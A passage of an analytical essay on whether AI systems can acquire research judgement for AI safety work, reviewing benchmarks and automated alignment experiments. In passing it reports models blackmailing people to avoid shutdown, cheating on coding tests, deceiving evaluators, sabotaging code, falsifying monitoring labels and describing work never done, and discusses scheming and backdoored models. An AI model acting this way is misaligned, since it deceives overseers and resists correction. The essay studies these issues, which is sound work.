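Ninety more tests of the same kind would add almost no information, while a test of the theory could change the decision. An experiment's value depends on what it has in common with the others, so a researcher who judged each proposal separately would keep choosing the wrong ones. Capabilities researchers face a milder version of this problem. Ten improvements that each work alone may not work together, but the team can train a model with all ten and check its score.

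Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, and the people who review their work also share biases. A reader commenting on Leike's essay argues that human science corrects itself mainly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. The reader adds that an agent uses judgement in every part of a project, even in choosing which results to plot, so reviewers can't check every judgement separately.

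Science has recovered from large shared errors before. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed to travel through. Experiments and a better theory eventually led physicists to abandon the idea, and nobody came to harm in the meantime. If a safety assessment is wrong, a company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith writes that after a failed training run "you pick yourself up; you try again", but a company may not get a second chance after a failed safety assessment.

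Learning from success is difficult as well. If a company judges a model safe, deploys it, and nothing bad happens, the judgement may have been right, or the model may be scheming and waiting for a better opportunity. A team could approve ten models in a row without clear feedback on its judgement.

Assessors can still practise on parts of the task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI agents can forecast groups of related events, where treating the events as independent gives the wrong answer. They also propose giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project that is too recent to be in their training data, and comparing how the agents and human researchers would continue it. Both exercises have known answers and would train some of the skill that an assessment requires, but neither involves a model that may be trying to deceive the assessor.

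### When new models change the subject

Safety researchers study AI models, and each new generation may behave differently from the last. Leike recalls that the first models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning had new problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on coding tests, and OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations. Many models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By September 2025, Anthropic had reduced such behaviour to almost nothing in its own tests. Yet in July 2026 it published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI. A researcher who had learned in early 2025 which scenarios make models misbehave would have had to relearn much of it within 18 months.

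Research taste can also fail suddenly. For example, if a model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time. Bowkis and colleagues raise this possibility as a problem for safety assessments, but it would also undermine a researcher's sense of which experiments to trust.

However, new models also make capabilities taste obsolete, as the Muon training method showed. The evidence doesn't show that safety taste loses more value with each new generation of models. Leike's finding that simple remedies kept working from one model to the next suggests the opposite. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments, according to Carlsmith, so researchers could relearn safety taste with relatively little of it.

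A stronger reason to expect safety taste to become obsolete faster is that safety researchers don't control how fast their subject changes. They are like the small team in a large field from the earlier model. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research and safety researchers run no more experiments, their taste halves. They can restore it by running twice as many experiments, so safety taste depends heavily on how much computing power companies set aside for safety.

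### What carries over

Most of the everyday skill of running experiments is the same in capabilities and safety research. A capabilities researcher who moves into safety still knows how to choose a fair comparison, how much results vary between runs, and when a small model is good enough for a first test. An AI system would presumably keep these skills too, so transfer is unlikely to be close to zero. The pivot penalty suggests that people lose something when they change topic, but it doesn't show that they lose more by moving into safety than by moving to any other topic.

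A researcher's sense of which results are valuable may carry over less well. Capabilities researchers learn to look for changes that raise a score, which is usually good news, while safety researchers often have to ask how a good score could be misleading. Their most useful experiment may be one that undermines the score. Someone who learned taste only from capabilities experiments would have had less practice at this, although anyone who has been fooled by a flawed benchmark has had some.

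AI systems might also need less taste than people do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a wide variety of ideas may do as well as good taste if results are all that matter. Leike proposes letting models try many things, including ones a person with taste would reject, then filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones. This works if someone can recognise a good finding. On a fuzzy question, filtering takes the same judgement that the models lacked, and repeating an experiment helps catch a chance result but not a flaw in the experiment's design.

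### Is the dividing line really safety?

Many of these arguments are about tasks that are hard to verify, and such tasks exist in both fields. An example of each combination helps to separate the two explanations:

| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Making a small language model learn faster | Planning several years of work towards much more capable AI |
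| Safety research | Getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker one | Judging whether a new model is scheming |

AI systems already do well at both tasks in the left-hand column. Claude Opus 5 could predict which changes would help small language models, and the agents that Wen, Qiu and colleagues built did better than human researchers at weak-to-strong learning. Weak-to-strong learning is a safety problem, so the second result would be surprising if the safety label were the main obstacle.

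Nobody has tested the right-hand column so directly. The closest evidence comes from open-ended AI research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It cites a test in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers firmly rejected them. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature report, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 took on the research questions of two new papers, one about controlling a chatbot's personality and the other about detecting faults in a type of neural network. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing for each, and the researchers who wrote the original papers marked its work.

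The authors scored the agent's work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and wrote a plausible review of earlier work. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. These are failures of taste more than of execution. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have favoured approaches like their own. Other researchers thought a more tightly controlled agent would have avoided some of the problems.

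The same contrast appears in sciences unrelated to AI safety. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents a working solution to each of 100 scientific problems and up to 12 hours to improve its score. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of them. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) asked nine agents to write follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, using directions from scientists' own unpublished work. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions.

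The gap between 86% and zero exaggerates the difference. Meeting every condition is harder than beating one score, and writing a whole paper is a longer task than improving a program. Most of the papers also failed an integrity check, often because they described work the agent had never done, which is a problem of honesty rather than taste. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* adds that pass-or-fail judgements can hide steady improvement. It describes a task that would have looked impossible to verify a few years ago, but only because early models' attempts were too poor to grade. Some tasks may therefore move from the right-hand column to the left as models improve.

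*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split within a single political science project. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. In the terms used earlier, the models' tactical taste is ahead of their strategic taste, and this gap isn't specific to safety research.

How easily people can verify a task therefore seems to explain more than whether it belongs to safety or capabilities research. But the two tasks in the right-hand column still differ in how their errors come to light. A bad plan for building more capable AI eventually leads to disappointing models, while a wrong verdict on a scheming model might be exposed only by a disaster. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong notes that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by revenue or global chip production,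 whereas alignment depends on human judgement to the end. For the hardest questions, Griffin's distinction between safe and unsafe feedback may matter more than whether people can verify the answer at all.

Amdahl's law implies that safety research could also fall behind capabilities research because more of it is hard to verify, even if AI systems are equally good at the easily verified tasks in both fields. Suppose AI does those tasks ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. If they make up 90% of the work in capabilities research and 50% in safety research, capabilities research goes 5.3 times as fast and safety research only 1.8 times. Those shares are invented, and the real gap may be smaller, since Leike says that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his field spends on research. But as AI takes over the other work, those decisions will make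 up more of what is left.

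## What do tests of AI judgement in safety research show?

AI models are only slightly better than chance at predicting which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Yet AI agents have done better than experienced researchers on safety problems with scored results. The tests differ so much that the difference in results may have little to do with taste.

### Judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced the first benchmark of how well models judge AI safety proposals. It began with 93 project ideas that professional researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each idea. Baig and colleagues kept some of these questions and added others, for a total of 45. Claude then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all.

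Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical AI-written idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal in total.

A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore let each proposal appear at most ten times, which left 92 pairs. They tested 19 models, some of which appear here:

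| Judge | Agreement with the researcher's preference |
|---|---|
| Other researchers | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |
| Coin toss | 50% |

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5's true rate could be from 50% to 70%. The margin should be wider still, because many pairs share a proposal. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would typically have scored about 60%, and the scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, close to the actual 5.1. This calculation is rough because models tend to make the same mistakes, but it means that Fable 5's lead could easily be luck. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that its lead is real.

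Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, against 76% for other researchers, a gap small enough to be chance. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, it scored only 31%. The models seem to have favoured proposals that answered the question well, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models gained an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs, but Fable 5's score on the other 74 fell from 69% to 61%.

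### How much did the researchers agree?

One reader objected that the comparison favoured people, because the researchers discussed the proposals while the models judged alone. The researchers hardly agreed before discussion. The next table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

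| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Only researchers who were strongly confident after discussion agreed with the others clearly more often than chance. Agreement was higher still on pairs that also had a large difference in scores, and the 77% comes from those pairs. Baig and colleagues justified these filters by showing that they raised agreement in the same data, so 77% may be slightly too high.

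One of the benchmark's creators accepted the reader's description of the test but defended the way it treated models. The creator argued that a model that reasons well should gain more from extra thinking time than from a scripted discussion, so the team varied how long the models could think. The creator conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

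This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't show how well a researcher would do alone. Someone could test that with the first-round scores, by checking how well each researcher's first impressions predict the final preferences of people they never spoke to, on the same 92 pairs. Another reader thought that both sides had too little to work with, since the researchers had only ten minutes per proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

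Discussion also can't fix every kind of disagreement. Of the 129 disagreements Baig and colleagues classified, 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily correct. Another 44% were about how well a technique would work, or how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Talking about these questions may bring people closer to agreement without making their judgements more accurate.

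The 92 preferences also come from only six researchers, one of whom supplied 38. A model could therefore do well partly by learning what one person likes. When models saw examples of the researchers' earlier scores, they often looked for the techniques each researcher favoured instead of judging the proposals more carefully.

### Can agreement show who is right?

Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the researchers preferred the right ones. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with the researchers because there is no better way to check answers to the hardest research questions.

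Agreement is good evidence if people make independent mistakes. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better. Two researchers who each pick it 87% of the time, with independent errors, will agree 77% of the time. A model that agrees with them 60% of the time must then be right about 64% of the time.

Now suppose the researchers share a fashionable view which is wrong about a fifth of the pairs, and each follows it 87% of the time. They still agree with each other 77% of the time, but a model that always picked the better proposal would agree with them only 72% of the time, so it would look worse than the researchers. The benchmark can't distinguish these two cases. A model with a high score would still be useful to a research mentor who wanted help sorting proposals, but the score would not show that the model could correct the mentor.

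*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by pairing experiments from prominent machine-learning papers with versions that contain one deliberate flaw, such as more tuning for one method than for its rival. Claude Opus 5, which scored 51% on TASTE, identified the sounder version whichever came first in 78% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Human checks suggest that about 86% of the planted flaws were real and serious enough to matter.

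This is a much easier task than choosing a research project, partly because the model can compare two almost identical designs. When Opus 5 rated each design by itself, it gave the sound one a higher score only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test also measures only whether a design is sound, not whether its question is worth asking.

### Guessing the missing experiments

Another kind of test checks whether models can work out how good researchers followed up a finding. In an August 2026 experiment, seven models saw only the main finding of each of four recent safety papers and tried to guess the hidden follow-up experiments. Each model could submit up to 64 proposals, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any of them was essentially the same as a hidden experiment.

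| Subject of the paper | Hidden findings | GPT-5.5, average found | Fable 5, average found | Found by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model values before fine-tuning | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their answers | 12 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Alignment during pretraining | 9 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Bad behaviour that appears only after a cue | 7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |

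Success varied about 1.4 times as much between papers as between models. In the hardest paper, researchers trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. The model passed standard safety tests but misbehaved when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the seven hidden findings were about inoculation prompting, training a model on bad examples while telling it to behave badly, so that it behaves well without that instruction. None of the tested models thought of the connection. Even when the experimenters revealed one of the five findings, three leading models found the most closely related one in only about a quarter of their attempts.

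It isn't clear that this was bad taste, because the models suggested sensible alternatives, such as asking a tester who hadn't seen the training data to look for the hidden cue, and the original authors took only one of many good routes. But *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers researchers published the following year, and in blinded reviews, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Failing to match human work may therefore be a bad sign on average, although this too rests on expert opinion.

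The scoring also rewards long lists. A model that matches six hidden experiments with 64 proposals has also made dozens of proposals that match nothing or repeat a match, and a team that could run only six experiments would need to know which to pick. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found at least as many hidden experiments as the much stronger Fable 5 on all four papers, perhaps because the test measures breadth more than judgement.

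The experimenters first reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had memorised one of the papers, because both models said they recognised it. Both were probably wrong, since a reader pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out two months before the paper, and in a new check no model could name any of the paper's authors. Three models named most of the fish paper's authors, but they may have known the names from a well-known earlier paper by the same team.

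The reader thought a better check would be to ask what the models remembered of the papers' contents, but both sides doubted that memorisation had affected the results. The reader was more worried about the small sample. With four papers and four attempts per model on each, the test can show that some papers are harder to predict than others, but it can't reliably rank the models.

### When safety research has a score

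Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the results of the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model closes. For example, if the weak teacher scores 60% on a test and the strong model would score 80% after learning from correct answers, the strong model closes half the gap if it scores 70% after learning from the weak teacher.

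Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their results, and closed 97%. The copies used 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics problems it hadn't been designed for, but only 47% on coding. Their second-best closed 75% in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method, but also that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, so a method can score very well without researchers learning much from it about larger models.

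The agents' lead over the two researchers is also poor evidence of better taste. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. Giving each agent a different starting point also helped. Without this, the agents settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still closed almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

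Chen and colleagues extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and testing them on a small model. The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents aimed at only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

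For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also chosen from about 150, while each problem had about four human ideas. Even if all the scores came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would typically beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations.

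Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. When agents can test hundreds of ideas in two days, a good first idea seems to matter little. It could matter far more for experiments that take a month, since a team can run only a few of them.

Another test used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the April attempt with Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 was working directly on the model and the audit that produced the score, so the result doesn't show that its methods transfer. Anthropic also hasn't tested whether the improvements in these experiments last through extensive further training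 on other tasks.

All these problems had scores, so the results are weak evidence about the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The results do show that AI agents can produce useful safety research without first matching researchers' taste in proposals.

### Why 60% and 82% don't compare

Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE, while Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of 82% of machine-learning results. The two tests have almost nothing in common, so these scores are not good evidence that AI judges capabilities research much better than safety research.

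| | TASTE | Machine-learning results |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the better of two proposals | Predict whether a change to a program raises its score |
| Correct answer | A researcher's preference | The measured result |
| Simple rule | Toss a coin: 50% | Trust the proposer's aim: about 75% |
| Human score | 77% | None |
| Best model | Fable 5 | Opus 5.5 |

Fable 5's 10-point lead over the simple rules on TASTE looks better than Opus 5.5's 7-point lead on a different test. This comparison is no fairer, because Opus 5.5 didn't know what the proposers were aiming for. Opus 5.5 is also a newer model and didn't take the TASTE test. Its predecessor, Opus 5, scored 51% on it.

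A human baseline alone wouldn't solve the problem. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems. The same AI programmer ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the result. Opus 5.5 matched the scores of each problem's best expert about 2.3 times as fast in computing time (error range 1.15 to 4.37).

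That is far better than Fable 5 does against researchers on TASTE. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, neither of which the people and models on TASTE had. Their topics even included making models resist adversarial prompts, which many people would call safety research.

### A test that could compare them

A fair test would change the field and keep everything else as similar as possible. Researchers could pair each safety problem with a capabilities problem that uses the same small model, takes as long to run and can be scored as reliably. For example, they could pair reducing a model's flattery of its users with improving its arithmetic. The two problems should have similar amounts of published research behind them, and the experiments should be too recent for their results to be in any model's training data.

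Models and human experts would each add experiments to a shared list. Before anyone ran the experiments, both groups would rank the whole list, first alone and then again after a discussion. Both would have the same access to earlier papers. One AI programmer would then carry out the experiments, as in TasteVal.

A test of how well a model chooses between experiments would have to run all of them, including those that everyone ranked last, so that the model's choices can be compared with the alternatives. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) ran all 415 small experiments that six models had proposed. The models' first choices were better than random picks, but not clearly better than the experiment each model had written down first.

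The score should be the share of the available gain that a judge captures, as in this invented example:

| Improvement in the benchmark, in points | Capabilities problems | Safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average experiment on the list | 2 | 1 |
| Best experiment on the list | 12 | 6 |
| Model's choice | 8 | 3.5 |
| Experts' choice | 7 | 4 |
| Share of the gain captured by the model | 60% | 50% |
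| Share of the gain captured by the experts | 50% | 60% |

The model's choices gain more than twice as many points in capabilities research as in safety research, but mostly because more points were available. The comparison with experts is more informative. The model is 10 percentage points ahead of them in capabilities research and 10 behind in safety research, which would be evidence of a real difference between the fields. If the experts also did worse on the safety problems, those problems might just be harder to judge.

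If a model picked the better of two experiments 70% of the time in one field and 60% in the other, the test would need about 350 independent choices in each field to detect the difference reliably. That is almost four times as many pairs as TASTE has.

Problems without a score need a different design, in which the organisers plant the answer. For the safety version, they could prepare two models that both pass ordinary tests, one with a hidden objective. For the capabilities version, they could prepare two training methods that both raise a test score, one only because the test questions had leaked into its training data. A contestant would design a few experiments, see the results, and decide which model had the hidden objective or which method really worked.

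Guessing would be right half the time in both versions. If a contestant's experiments raised that to 80%, the gain of 30 percentage points would come close to a direct measure of the value of information. But planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, and people can only plant dangers they have thought of.

The same set-up could measure how much taste transfers from capabilities research to safety research. Researchers would give one copy of a model records of past capabilities experiments, a second copy an equal number of safety records, and a third copy none. If safety records improved choices on safety problems by 10 percentage points over the third copy, and capabilities records improved them by 5, half of the benefit would have transferred. The researchers would also have to test how much safety records help with capabilities problems, because if half of the benefit transferred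 in that direction too, moving into safety research would be no harder than moving out of it.
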